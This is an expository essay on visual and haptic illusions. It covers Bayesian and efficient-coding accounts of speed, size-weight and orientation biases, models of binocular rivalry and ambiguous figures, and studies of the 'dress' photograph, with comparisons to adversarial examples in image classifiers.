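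Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, estimated the prior that best explained two people's judgments of which of two gratings moved faster, across many speeds and contrasts. This prior favored slow speeds, but gave fast ones much more probability than a Gaussian does. It was still unclear whether the prior matches the distribution of speeds that cross the retina, because eye, head and body movements make those speeds hard to measure.

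### The Müller-Lyer figure and natural scenes

In *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image-source relationships*, Howe and Purves (2005) used images of natural scenes with a recorded distance for every point to look for the physical surfaces that could project a line with fins. According to the review *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, the sources of a line with folded-back fins tend to lie in a single plane, while those of a line with outward fins do so less often.

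Howe and Purves propose that a line's perceived length depends on how its length ranks among the lines that occur with the same fins. If a line is longer than 70% of those found with outward fins but only 60% of those found with folded-back fins, it should look longer with the outward fins. This explanation keeps Gregory's idea that the fins carry information about the scene but does not require them to resemble the corner of a room.

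A rank-based account of perceived length is weaker evidence for good inference than it first appears. A rank is not an estimate of any physical length, so a visual system that used ranks would be tuned to natural scenes but would not necessarily make the best guess about the scene in view.

### Patterns that look faster when faint

The slow-speed prior predicts that lowering the contrast of a moving pattern should never make it look faster, but this may be false at high speeds. In 1982 Peter Thompson reported that lowering a grating's contrast makes it look faster when more than about eight of its stripes pass a given point each second. A stricter experiment in 1992 did not give reliable data at such speeds, but Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005), in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*, confirmed that fast gratings can look faster at low contrast.

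Their alternative has no prior. One channel in the visual system responds best to slow change and another to fast change, and perceived speed is the fast channel's response divided by the slow one's. At slow speeds, lowering the contrast weakens the fast channel proportionately more, so perceived speed falls. At high speeds, it weakens the slow channel proportionately more, so perceived speed rises.

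Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, had five people compare the speeds of gratings at 10% and 70% contrast. On a bright screen, the fainter grating looked slower at up to 8 stripes per second and faster at 16. When the screen was a tenth as bright, the bias had already vanished at 8. The ratio model predicts this shift. People's ability to tell speeds apart also did not differ significantly between high and low contrast, although the Bayesian explanation requires faint patterns to be noisier.

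In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) had found no clear reversal. They tested six people over five days, at up to 24 stripes per second. Only one showed any sign of a reversal, in one condition, and it was not statistically significant. The ratio model alone could not fit their data. A Bayesian model explained 78% of the variance, and feeding it the ratio model's output raised that to 85%. Hassan and Hammett objected that the best-fitting channels in this combined model were no longer physiologically plausible.

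More recent work has questioned the role of noise. Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, measured how well people could discriminate the speeds of a high-contrast and a low-contrast grating. The threshold was smaller when the experimenter adjusted the speed of the high-contrast grating. If contrast affected only noise, the threshold would be the same whichever grating was adjusted, because the pair's total noise would not change. Yu and colleagues suggest that contrast may change how steeply the visual response rises with speed, which would make low-contrast gratings look slow without any prior. *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect* (2025) tested a related prediction, that objects look slower when people follow them with their eyes because pursuit makes the measurement less precise. With 50 participants, the researchers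 did not find the large difference they expected.

Slow-moving patterns look slower when they are faint, and this effect is well established. The Bayesian explanation is much less secure, because it depends on a difference in noise that two of these experiments did not support.

### The size-weight illusion

One illusion involving touch is harder to explain as an error of good inference. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects usually are heavier, so a prior based on experience should make the larger one feel heavier.

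Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, argued that the usual model leaves out density. In their first experiment, 30 people lifted pairs of equally heavy cubes, with sides from about 5 to 15 cm, and rated the weight of one cube relative to a value of 10 for the other. The illusion grew with the difference in size and with the weight of the cubes. Their model compares three hypotheses: the cubes are equally dense, the smaller is denser, or the larger is denser. Before lifting, equal density is the most probable hypothesis, and it implies that the larger cube is heavier. The equal weights fit that hypothesis poorly and favor the one in which the smaller cube is denser. Under that hypothesis the smaller cube is likely to be heavier, which shifts the model's final estimate toward a heavier small cube.

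Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, derived the same illusion without competing hypotheses. Size and weight are correlated in everyday objects, and Bays found that people judge weight more precisely when an object has a common combination of the two. Given this uneven precision, Bayesian estimation predicts the strength of the illusion. The commentary *Can resources save rationality?* (2020) had expressed doubt that the mind's limited resources could explain an error in this direction, and Bays's model is a fairly direct answer.

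### Efficient coding and biases away from the prior

Bays relied on efficient coding, the theory that the brain represents common stimuli more precisely than rare ones. Wei and Stocker (2015) had used this theory in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* to explain visual biases that point away from the prior. For example, people tend to see a line near vertical as more tilted than it is, even though vertical and horizontal edges are especially common.

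In this model, precision is proportional to the prior, so if one orientation is twice as common as another, people should detect a change half as large. The model works like an internal scale with marks closer together near vertical, spaced so that equal numbers of real-world lines fall between each pair. Suppose a line tilted by 10 degrees falls on one mark, and the neighboring marks are at 8 and 14 degrees. Internal noise is equally likely to shift the signal by one mark either way. Tilts of 8 and 14 degrees remain equally probable after accounting for the prior, because the spacing already reflects it. Their average is 11 degrees, so the line looks too tilted.

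Noise in the image itself, such as haze, instead spreads the measurement evenly in degrees, so the usual pull toward the common orientation returns. Wei and Stocker found that both predictions matched published data on orientation and on the spacing of stripes. *Attraction and repulsion in perception and working memory as complementary outcomes* (Gekas, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later extension in which the direction of the bias depends on whether the prior or the precision changes faster near the stimulus.

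The blog post *Repulsion from the Prior* (2017) identifies a limit to this explanation. If every value looked farther from the average than it is, the estimates would vary more than the true values. But estimates that minimize squared error can't vary more than the quantity they estimate, so an ideal observer can't exaggerate everywhere. The post suggests, as one possibility, that Wei and Stocker's result holds locally but fails at the extremes. Later theory fits that suggestion, since it includes an inward pull from the ends of a limited range.

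Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, showed that a network can learn both biases. They trained it to reconstruct noisy images of striped patches, most of them close to vertical or horizontal. Its reconstructions shifted toward these common orientations when the image was noisy, and away from them when the researchers instead added noise to the network's internal code. They did not specify a prior over orientations or a likelihood, but they did force the network to compress each image into five numbers.

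Gekas and colleagues also describe alternatives to efficient coding in which early sensory adaptation pushes percepts away from recent stimuli and later decisions pull them back. Another alternative is a model whose neural connections weaken after moderate activity and strengthen after strong activity. It produces both kinds of bias without assuming that the brain is rational.

### The charge of telling just-so stories

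A Bayesian model can fit almost any percept if researchers have enough freedom to choose its prior, likelihood and measure of error. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this criticism in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), arguing that researchers often choose these components after seeing the data and seldom test the resulting model against a simpler, non-Bayesian one.

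The studies above show how much freedom researchers have in choosing priors and models. Hassan and Hammett quote Stocker and Simoncelli as saying that their own model could fit the speed reversal "with a prior that increases at high speeds". Peters and colleagues gave equal density a probability of 80% because their cubes looked alike, though they noted that everyday objects of different sizes rarely have the same density. Two different Bayesian explanations both fit the size-weight illusion. This freedom becomes a problem when researchers attribute differences between groups of people to "weak priors".

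Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied the same year that Bayesian modeling is a framework for building theories, so experiments test particular models and not the framework. They also objected that Bowers and Davis had not compared the framework with a specific alternative. But if experiments test only particular models, one model's success is little evidence for the next. Bowers and Davis's criticism is weakest where something other than the illusion fixes the prior. Wei and Stocker's model is fully determined once the distribution of natural stimuli is known, and Bays tied precision to the estimated sizes and weights of everyday objects. The slow-speed prior is more open to the criticism, because researchers infer it from the same kind of judgments that it is supposed to explain.

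### The argument from optimality

Weiss and colleagues concluded that many motion illusions result from a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions". Applied to illusions in general and to the comparison with adversarial examples, the argument runs as follows:

1. An image leaves the scene that produced it uncertain.
2. Under uncertainty, the estimate with the smallest average error combines the measurement with an accurate prior.
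3. Human vision computes something close to that estimate, with priors that suit the world.
4. Such an estimate is systematically wrong for some inputs.
5. Illusions are errors of this kind.
6. Illusions are therefore the price of a good design, whereas adversarial examples reveal a bad one.

Viewers face real uncertainty about reflectance and faint motion. Uncertainty is less evident in the Müller-Lyer figure, whose lines have clearly visible ends, or in the Ebbinghaus figure, whose effect is far larger than the smallest size difference people can detect. The claim about the smallest average error is a mathematical result, but it holds only if the prior is accurate, and which estimate has the smallest average error depends on how errors are scored.

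Researchers dispute whether human vision works this way, and the answer probably differs between illusions. The checker shadow fits the argument well. The evidence on perceived speed is mixed, and the timing explanation of the rotating snakes does not involve a prior. Even if vision is close to optimal overall, a given illusion may come from a part of the visual system that is not.

The speed example shows why an optimal observer must make some errors. If the noise is 4 and an object's true speed is 10, the observer's estimates average 5, with a mean squared error of 29, compared with 16 for someone who relies on the measurement alone. Using the prior is worse whenever the true speed exceeds about 6.9 in either direction. If the prior is accurate, that happens about 8% of the time, and the gains in the other 92% outweigh the losses.

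The same arithmetic undermines the last step. A small average error does not limit the error on rare inputs, and adversarially perturbed images almost never occur among ordinary photographs. A classifier can therefore be close to optimal on average and still fail on nearly every perturbed image.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a stronger reason for doubt in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed training photographs so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong category, then labeled the photographs with those categories. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the category in ordinary photographs. In 2023 Ang Li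 and colleagues found that such patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, so they may not reflect general facts about the world as much as the 2019 result suggested.

Average-case optimality alone cannot distinguish illusions from adversarial examples. If a classifier relies on faint patterns because they usually predict the right category, its adversarial errors also result from a strategy that works well on average. Training a classifier to resist perturbations often lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs, much as removing the slow-speed prior would raise the observer's average error from 8 to 16.

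The two worked examples differ more clearly in their sensitivity to small changes. If the measured speed changes by 1, the Gaussian observer's estimate changes by 0.94 when the noise is 1 and by 0.5 when the noise is 4, and it can never change by more than 1. In the linear classifier, many tiny changes to pixel values together reversed the answer. The observer's limit applies only after it has a measurement, though, and an image could still cause errors in the earlier stage that turns light into a measured speed. The rotating snakes may be an example, since their illusory motion seems to begin in the timing of early signals.

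## Ambiguous figures, binocular rivalry and the decision boundary

The observer in the speed example always gives the same answer to the same measurement, but a person looking at a Necker cube sees it face one way for a few seconds and then flip, although the drawing hasn't changed. The duck-rabbit, a drawing whose two long prongs can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears, flips between categories. A classifier also has inputs on which its answer is finely balanced. These make up its decision boundary, where its answer changes from one category to another. Ambiguous figures are therefore an obvious place to look for a human decision boundary.

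### How percepts alternate

Binocular rivalry is the best-studied form of perceptual alternation. It occurs when each eye receives a different image, such as vertical stripes in one and horizontal stripes in the other, so it doesn't require an ambiguous drawing. Levelt (1965), in *Binocular Rivalry*, described the result as a constantly changing mosaic in which only one set of stripes is visible at each crossing. With small images, one eye's view usually disappears for a while and then returns.

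The timing is irregular but has a typical pattern. Brascamp, Klink and Levelt (2015), in *The ‘laws’ of binocular rivalry*, describe Levelt's original recordings, in which ten people pressed a button for as long as they saw a black disc shown to the right eye. For nine of them, the standard deviation of the periods was about half the mean. A gamma distribution fitted the data:

f(t) = (λ/3!) (λt)³ e^(−λt).

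Levelt's distribution describes the total time taken by four random events in a row, each with an average wait of 1/λ. This wait was 650 milliseconds, so each percept lasted 2.6 seconds on average. If a flip were equally likely at every moment, 22% of percepts would last less than a quarter of the average. Under Levelt's distribution only about 2% do, so a percept is unlikely to flip soon after it appears.

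### Levelt's propositions

Levelt also proposed four rules for how these periods depend on stimulus strength, which is roughly an image's power to suppress its rival. Higher contrast, sharper contours and more motion all increase it. Brascamp and colleagues revised the rules to fit fifty years of later experiments:

1. Strengthening one eye's image increases the share of time for which people see it.
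2. Widening the difference in strength between the images mainly lengthens the periods of the stronger one.
3. Widening the difference also makes alternation slower.
4. Strengthening both images equally usually makes alternation faster, but the effect may reverse when both are barely visible.

If two equally strong images each dominate for 2.5 seconds at a time, perception flips 24 times a minute. If weakening the left image lengthens the right image's periods to 5 seconds but leaves the left image's at 2.5, the left image's share of the time falls from 50% to 33% and the rate falls to 16 flips a minute.

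In Levelt's version of the second rule, changing one image affects only the other image's periods. His ten observers each made four one-minute recordings. Blurring or fading the left image lengthened the right image's periods without changing the left image's. But the right image was strong throughout. Later experiments paired a weak fixed image with one that grew stronger, and the changing image's own periods lengthened most. The revised rule covers both results.

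Levelt's first law is now almost true by definition, because researchers identify the stronger image by its larger share of viewing time, and the third law follows from the second. The second and fourth laws are more informative, and they also hold outside rivalry, for example when people view a transparent sphere of moving dots whose direction of rotation is ambiguous. But Skerswetat, Formankiewicz and Waugh (2018), in *Levelt's laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete*, found that none of the laws held when a pattern defined by differences in brightness competed with one defined by differences in contrast.

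### Mutual inhibition with adaptation

Most models of rivalry have two populations of nerve cells, one for each percept, that inhibit each other. Alternation then works as follows:

1. One population, A, gains a small lead and suppresses the other, B. The viewer sees A's image.
2. A's activity makes it adapt, so its response and its hold on B weaken. Meanwhile B recovers from the adaptation it built up when it was last active.
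3. At a critical point B overcomes the inhibition and suppresses A. The percept flips, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

A simple calculation shows why the stronger image's periods change most. Suppose that B's adaptation starts at 1 and decays exponentially with time constant τ, and that B takes over when it reaches a level c. The wait is

t = τ ln(1/c).

If B's image is weak, its adaptation has to decay a long way, perhaps to c = 0.10, which takes 2.30τ. Lowering c to 0.08 adds 0.22τ. If B's image is strong and c is 0.50, the wait is 0.69τ, and lowering c by the same amount adds 0.04τ. The long waits occur while the stronger image is visible, so a change in strength affects those periods most. Brascamp and colleagues take this explanation from a 2007 analysis by Hugh Wilson.

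The fourth rule suggests that a flip happens when the suppressed population breaks through. Strengthening both images should help it do so and make flips more frequent, as experiments usually find. If flips happened because the dominant population weakened, stronger images would keep it active for longer.

Levelt's experiment supports the inhibition in this model, since changing one image altered how long the other stayed dominant. It is weaker evidence for adaptation. If adaptation alone drove the switching, the model would alternate at regular intervals, so it also needs some source of randomness.

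### Noise and two wells

In another family of models, randomness causes the flips. The state of the visual system behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, or wells, one for each percept. Random activity jostles the ball, which usually rolls back down but occasionally crosses the ridge into the other well. The rate of crossing is roughly

r = r₀ e^(−h/D),

where h is the height of the ridge above the current well, D is the strength of the noise and r₀ is a constant. If h/D falls from 5 to 4, crossings become 2.7 times as frequent. Strengthening one image deepens its well, so the ball stays there longer.

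With a fixed landscape, a flip is equally likely at every moment, which would produce far too many very short periods. Rubén Moreno-Bote developed a model in which alternation stops without noise. *Noise-induced alternations in attractor models of perceptual bistability* reports that this model needs a precise balance between noise and adaptation to produce realistic durations. The review *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* describes two analyses that place human vision in a middle range where neither noise nor adaptation dominates.

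The order of the periods is a further test. If a long look at one image leaves the neurons that respond to it unusually adapted, that image's next period should be short. *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* reports an experiment in which six practiced observers viewed striped discs at five contrasts, from 6.25% to 100%, with every pairing of contrasts between the two eyes. Periods tended to be followed by others of similar length, including the next period of the same image. A standard model with adaptation and noise, fitted to the same observers' data, predicted the opposite for periods of the same image.

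The researchers' model has four pools of 25 units, each with two wells. Two pools collect evidence for the two images, and the other two compete to decide the percept. Noise flips units one by one, and the winning pool suppresses the evidence for its own image, so the percept switches only after enough of these small changes have accumulated. The model reproduced the positive correlations and also predicted that they would grow with contrast, a trend the researchers had not used to fit it. Suppressing the winner's evidence has much of the effect that adaptation has in other models, so this is still not a pure noise model.

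### Alternation as sampling

These models describe how alternation could happen, but not what it might be good for. The Bayesian accounts of the last section don't explain this either, because an observer who always chose the most probable scene would settle on one reading. For an ambiguous figure, the posterior has two peaks, one for each plausible scene. If the brain draws samples from the posterior, some will fall near one peak and some near the other.

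In *Theory and Dynamics of Perceptual Bistability*, Schrater and Sundareswara proposed a version with memory, in which the brain keeps drawing interpretations and stores a good one along with its probability. The stored probability decays with time because old information about a scene becomes less reliable. A new sample replaces the stored one when its probability is higher, and the viewer notices a flip if the new sample comes from the other peak.

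Schrater and Sundareswara tested the idea with 18 people, who watched a Necker cube surrounded by unambiguous cubes. Each person saw 100 such displays and gave ten responses to each. Viewers of a Necker cube usually see it as if looking down on it. Surrounding it with cubes seen from below raised the share of "looking up" responses from 30% to 55%. If these shares matched the posterior probabilities, the odds of looking up rose from 0.43 to 1.22, so the surrounding cubes counted as evidence about 2.9 times as likely under the "looking up" reading as under the other. The average time a reading lasted also changed by about two seconds, as the model predicted. Schrater and Sundareswara did not consider this a strong test, and they were right, because almost any model predicts that strengthening one reading will increase its share.

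*Multistability and Perceptual Inference* (Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum, 2012) removed the special memory. Its model infers a single scene from the two eyes' images and allows that part of one eye's image may be misleading, for instance because something blocks that eye's view. The model uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through possible scenes in small random steps and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step redraws one small part of the scene given its neighbors and the input. Neighboring parts tend to agree, so the scene stays close to one eye's image until enough parts have changed.

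The delays add up to a gamma-like distribution, as in Levelt's four-event description. The model also produces the patchy mixtures that people see with large images and the outward spread of a new percept from one spot. Gershman and colleagues compared the model with published human data and ran no new experiment. The gamma curve fitted to their simulated periods had a shape parameter of 1.44, which makes the standard deviation about 83% of the mean, compared with the 50% that Levelt found. They acknowledge that their claim that the process is rational is weakened because representing a posterior takes many samples, while their simulated viewer keeps only the latest.

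Sampling and adaptation can be compatible explanations of perceptual switching. In *Neuronal Adaptation for Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference in Perceptual Bistability*, Reichert, Series and Storkey (2011) combined them in one network and argued that adaptation improves the sampling. This is plausible because a sampler can get stuck on one peak of the probability distribution, and adaptation would move it away.

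### Comparing the two kinds of boundary

Researchers can locate a boundary in human vision by gradually changing an ambiguous figure. *Visual perception affected by motivation and alertness* describes a Necker cube in which the contrast of three inner lines controls how strongly the drawing favors one orientation. The boundary is the contrast at which viewers are equally likely to see either orientation. The point of subjective equality in the Müller-Lyer experiment is the same kind of boundary, between "wider" and "narrower".

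At the decision boundary, the smallest change reverses a classifier's answer but only shifts the odds of a person's answer. In the formula for the Müller-Lyer experiment, a comparison wider than the point of subjective equality by a tenth of σ looks wider 54% of the time instead of 50%, so the person may well give the same answer as before.

A person's answer can also reverse while the image stays the same. A typical image classifier computes a fixed function f(x), so the same picture always gets the same label. Human perception is closer to f(x, s), where s is the changing state of the visual system. Any decision boundary then divides combinations of image and state, so a change in s can carry a viewer across it while x stays fixed.

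The visual system's internal state depends partly on the recent past. Klink, van Ee and colleagues (2008) note that even the first percept of a balanced figure is not random but depends on the timing of its presentation, which they attribute to internal states that change over time. The two-well model implies that the recent past should also matter when a figure changes gradually. If the lines of a cube slowly shift to favor the other reading, the old percept should persist past the balanced point. If the lines then shift back, the new percept should persist past that point in the other direction. The same drawing would therefore look different depending on which drawings came before it.

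People who have watched a figure flip usually know that it has two readings. They may not know this at first, since some figures do not switch until someone points out the alternative. The photograph of the dress divides viewers but rarely alternates for any of them. A classifier also assigns probabilities to alternative categories, and near the decision boundary the probabilities of the competing categories are almost equal. But the perturbation in the earlier linear example pushed the score far past the boundary, so the classifier gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. A viewer of the duck-rabbit therefore has better information about the ambiguity than that classifier has about its error.

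### Whether ordinary images lie near a boundary

An adversarial example made with a small perturbation does require a nearby boundary. If x gets the right answer and x + δ the wrong one, the straight path between them must cross the boundary somewhere, at a distance no greater than the size of δ. In the linear example, the average weight was 0.01 and there were 150,528 pixel values, so the L∞ distance from an image with a score of 10 to the boundary is

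10 / (0.01 × 150,528) ≈ 0.0066,

or about 1.7 steps on the 0–255 scale.

Other errors can occur far from the decision boundary. An adversarial patch makes a large change to an image, and an unaltered photograph in ImageNet-A may lie deep inside the region that a network assigns to the wrong category. The hollow-face illusion seems to be a human error of this kind. Seen from a distance, the hollow mask looks convex and stays that way, without the alternation that would suggest two closely matched interpretations.

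Ambiguous figures show that human vision has decision boundaries, but these figures were drawn to lie on them. The Necker cube is balanced between two readings because it has no shading or hidden edges, which would settle the orientation of a real box. Switching between the readings isn't an error, whereas an adversarial example starts from a picture with one right answer. The cube doesn't imply that a small change could make people see a photograph of a cat as something else.

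Levelt's third rule seems to offer a test of how close an image is to a decision boundary, because alternation is fastest when two readings are balanced and slows as one becomes stronger. People can look at a clear photograph of a cat for minutes without seeing it turn into another animal, which suggests that no boundary is close enough for the visual system's random fluctuations to push perception across it.

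That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a classifier would pass the same test. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. In the linear example, they would have to be about 2.6 times the full range from black to white to offset a score of 10, even though the boundary is only 1.7 steps away. The stability of ordinary percepts therefore doesn't rule out a nearby boundary. To find one, researchers would have to start from ordinary pictures and search for the small changes that move human judgments most.

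## The dress photograph and assumptions about lighting

In February 2015 an unaltered photograph of a dress became famous because people could not agree on its colors. Cecilia Bleasdale had taken it with her phone in an English shop, and she planned to wear the dress to her daughter's wedding. The dress was blue with black lace. When the picture reached Tumblr, many people saw white cloth with gold lace, and viewers disagreed even while looking at the same screen. Wallisch (2017), in *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, notes that earlier color illusions had seemed to shift everyone's perception in the same direction.

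### One set of pixels, two dresses

Color constancy is the ability to see a surface as much the same color when the light on it changes. A white shirt looks white at noon and under a yellow lamp, although it sends quite different light to the eye. As with the checker shadow, the light reaching the eye is reflectance multiplied by illumination, but color requires a separate multiplication for red, green and blue.

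Suppose that a camera records red, green and blue values of 24, 32 and 40 from the cloth of a dress, and 15, 10 and 5 from its lace. At least two scenes would produce exactly these values:

| Light on the dress (red, green, blue) | Reflectance of the cloth | Reflectance of the lace |
|---|---|---|
| Bright and warm: 300, 200, 100 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.40 (blue) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 (black) |
| Bluish shadow: 30, 40, 50 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 (white) | 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 (gold) |

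In the red channel, for example, multiplying the light's intensity by the cloth's reflectance gives 300 × 0.08 = 24 in the first scene and 30 × 0.80 = 24 in the second. The camera records six numbers, but they depend on nine unknowns, three for the light and six for the two surfaces. A viewer has to infer the color of the light from the rest of the picture or from a prior assumption about lighting.

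The rest of Bleasdale's picture is little help in judging the lighting. Wallisch notes that its upper part suggests daylight and its lower part artificial light. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, add that the colors of the cloth, the lace and the background all lie near one line in color space. The contrast between dress and background could therefore come from the dress itself or from a difference in lighting. That line also runs close to the daylight locus, the range of colors from blue to yellow that daylight takes on.

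Two groups tested whether that last coincidence matters by changing the colors. Gegenfurtner, Bloj and Toscani (2015), in *The many colours of 'the dress'*, rotated the dress's colors by 90 degrees around the color circle, and none of their observers still called it white, seeing pink or red instead. Winkler, Spillmann and colleagues (2015), in *Asymmetries in blue-yellow color perception and in the color of 'the dress'*, asked 87 students about the lighter stripes. In the original, 45% called them white and 44% blue. When the researchers reversed the colors, 94% called the stripes yellow or gold and nobody called them white. Winkler and colleagues think people tend to attribute a bluish tint to the lighting, because shadows and light from the sky are bluish, but a yellowish tint to the object.

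### How many people see each dress

The largest surveys differ on which percept is more common, and they also used different question formats. Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, let people name the colors in their own words. Wallisch surveyed people in 2015 and again in 2016, giving them a list to choose from and asking what they had seen the first time. Mahroo, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Do twins share the same dress code?*, had twins choose between the two main answers.

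| Study | People | White and gold | Blue and black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Wallisch, 2015 survey | 8,084 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Wallisch, 2016 survey | 5,333 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| Mahroo and colleagues | 466 | 70% | 29% | under 1% |

The size of the picture may explain part of the difference. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed it at 36% of its original size, and in a follow-up they found that larger versions produced more white-and-gold answers. They estimated that enlarging the picture from 10% to 150% of its original size would raise the odds of that answer by about 75%. Blurring it produced fewer white-and-gold answers. The percentage of people who see the dress as white and gold therefore depends on how the picture is shown.

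The split is also smaller than the two labels suggest. Gegenfurtner and colleagues had 15 people adjust a disc on a calibrated screen until it matched the cloth. On a scale where 1 is the screen's maximum, the red, green and blue values averaged 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 among the five people who saw blue and black, and 0.49, 0.55 and 0.71 among the ten who saw white and gold. Both groups chose a bluish color, but the white-and-gold group's was more than twice as bright. The researchers concluded that people really disagree about whether the dress is light blue or dark blue. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues tested many more people and found that the matches also differed in hue and clustered around three peaks, so differences in lightness probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

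### Whether viewers assume different lighting

The usual explanation of the dress combines three claims that need separate evidence: viewers make different assumptions about the lighting, those assumptions cause them to see different colors, and each person's assumption comes from their life history.

There is good evidence that viewers differ in their assumptions about the lighting. Witzel and colleagues had 31 people match the colors of the dress and of the light they thought was falling on it. The bluer the light people assumed, the less blue they saw the dress. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, inserted a sphere into the photograph and asked people to adjust it until it looked like a white sphere in that scene. When the sphere was in the foreground, people who saw a white dress tended to make it bluer than people who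 saw a blue dress did. The groups did not differ in their estimates of the light's strength or direction. However, Martinovic (2019), in *Dressing Up for a BBQ on a Blurry Street*, found that white-and-gold viewers were more likely to report light from behind.

Wallisch asked people whether the dress was in shadow. The share who saw white and gold varied with their answer, by about 20 percentage points in the first survey and 40 in the second. Gender had a much smaller and unreliable effect.

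However, all these people had already seen the dress when they judged the light. A viewer who sees the cloth as white has little choice but to judge the light as bluish, because white cloth sends bluish light to the eye only if bluish light falls on it. The correlations show that people's judgments of the dress and the light are consistent with each other, but either judgment could have come first.

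### Whether the assumption causes the color

To find out whether the assumption about lighting shapes the perceived color or the reverse, researchers have to change the assumed lighting and see whether the color changes too. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues pasted the dress, with its pixels unchanged, onto a woman standing in either warm light or bluish shadow. In the warm scene, 64% of those who had originally seen white and gold switched to blue and black. In the cool scene, 80% of those who had seen blue and black switched to white and gold.

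These large effects show that cues to the lighting can determine what color the dress appears. They are weaker evidence about the original photograph, which lacks such clear cues. The new surroundings also differed in color from the old ones, and local color contrast might change how the dress looks even if viewers infer nothing about the lighting.

The second experiment by Witzel and colleagues avoids both problems. They first showed people a version of the picture with unambiguous lighting, and then the original. Everyone judged the same final image, but the earlier one could influence the colors they saw in it. *Computational modeling of color perception with biologically plausible spiking neural networks* notes, however, that the earlier picture did not predict what every observer saw, and that other factors may matter too.

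First impressions also seem to last. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which researchers covered parts of the photograph to influence the colors people first saw. Very few people saw the colors change when the covers came off, and the researchers suggested that people learn the colors in a single exposure. In the surveys, only about 1% of people said the colors kept switching, but in the study by Lafer-Sousa and colleagues, 45% of those who already knew the picture said its colors had changed for them at some point.

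Removing information about the lighting should make viewers disagree less about the dress's colors. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, showed a scrambled version of the picture to 24 people from each camp and found that the difference between the groups shrank.

It is still unclear which viewers rely more on such cues. Toscani and colleagues found that changing the context mainly affected people who saw a white dress, whereas in the pasted scenes the people who had seen blue and black switched more often. The experiments support the causal claim well, whichever group relies more on the cues.

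### Whether life history sets the assumption

Lafer-Sousa and colleagues suggested that people who spend more time in daylight come to expect bluish light, while people who are up at night expect the warm light of traditional bulbs. If so, early risers should see the dress as white and gold more often. The researchers asked people when they woke and slept, and found a slight trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

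Wallisch had nearly ten times as many participants and did find the effect. The more strongly people identified as early risers, the more often they saw white and gold, and late risers were more likely to assume artificial light. According to BuzzFeed News' *The Color You See "The Dress" Might Depend On When You Wake*, a strong early riser in the first survey was 11% more likely to see white and gold than a strong late riser. In Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw "The Dress" Differently* (2017), Wallisch called the effect subtle and explained that sleeping habits are only a proxy for a person's light exposure. That explanation is reasonable, but these surveys didn't measure light exposure.

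The twin study limits how much genes could explain. Its measure, concordance, is the chance that the twin of someone who sees the rarer colors, blue and black, sees them too. Hossain, Yonova-Doing and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating relative genetic and environmental contributions to subjective perceptions of the colour*, an earlier report from the same project, calculate it as

2C / (2C + D),

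where C is the number of pairs in which both twins see blue and black and D is the number in which only one does. If 10 pairs agree and 20 disagree, concordance is 20/40, or 0.5. Since 29% of the full sample chose blue and black, pairing strangers at random would give about 0.29. Mahroo and colleagues found 0.46 for identical twins and 0.36 for fraternal twins. They estimated that genes account for 34% of the variation, with a confidence interval from 5% to 59%. The earlier report, with only 64 pairs, had found a much wider gap, 0.67 against 0.18.

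In a twin model, the remaining 66% includes inconsistent answers and chance, such as a first impression that happened to go one way and stuck, as well as any effects of experience. It therefore does not measure exposure to daylight, though people often read it as support for explanations based on experience.

Physical differences between eyes may also contribute. Rabin, Houser and colleagues, whom Wallisch cites, found in *Blue-Black or White-Gold?* (2016) that people with denser yellow pigment in the central retina were more likely to see white and gold, though the effect was modest. In Wallisch's data, the share seeing white and gold rose from about 50% in late adolescence to just over 60% in middle age, then began falling at 65, reaching about 30% at 75. This pattern is harder to interpret because older people have yellower lenses but also have different routines and grew up under different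 lights.

Witzel and colleagues doubt that the photograph reveals lasting differences in color vision. They think people make up an assumption on the spot to make sense of this particular scene. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this view, with no strong relation between the color a person calls "white" and how that person sees the dress. The claim about life history has the weakest support of the three.

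### The crocs and the socks

An explanation built around one photograph may fit only that photograph. Wallisch and Karlovich (2019), in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks*, therefore tried to make a new picture that would divide people, using plastic clogs (Crocs) and white tube socks. They worked as follows:

1. Choose an object that could plausibly be almost any color, such as a pink clog, and put it on a plain black background.
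2. Shine light of the complementary color on it, so that it reflects roughly equal red, green and blue and its pixels are gray.
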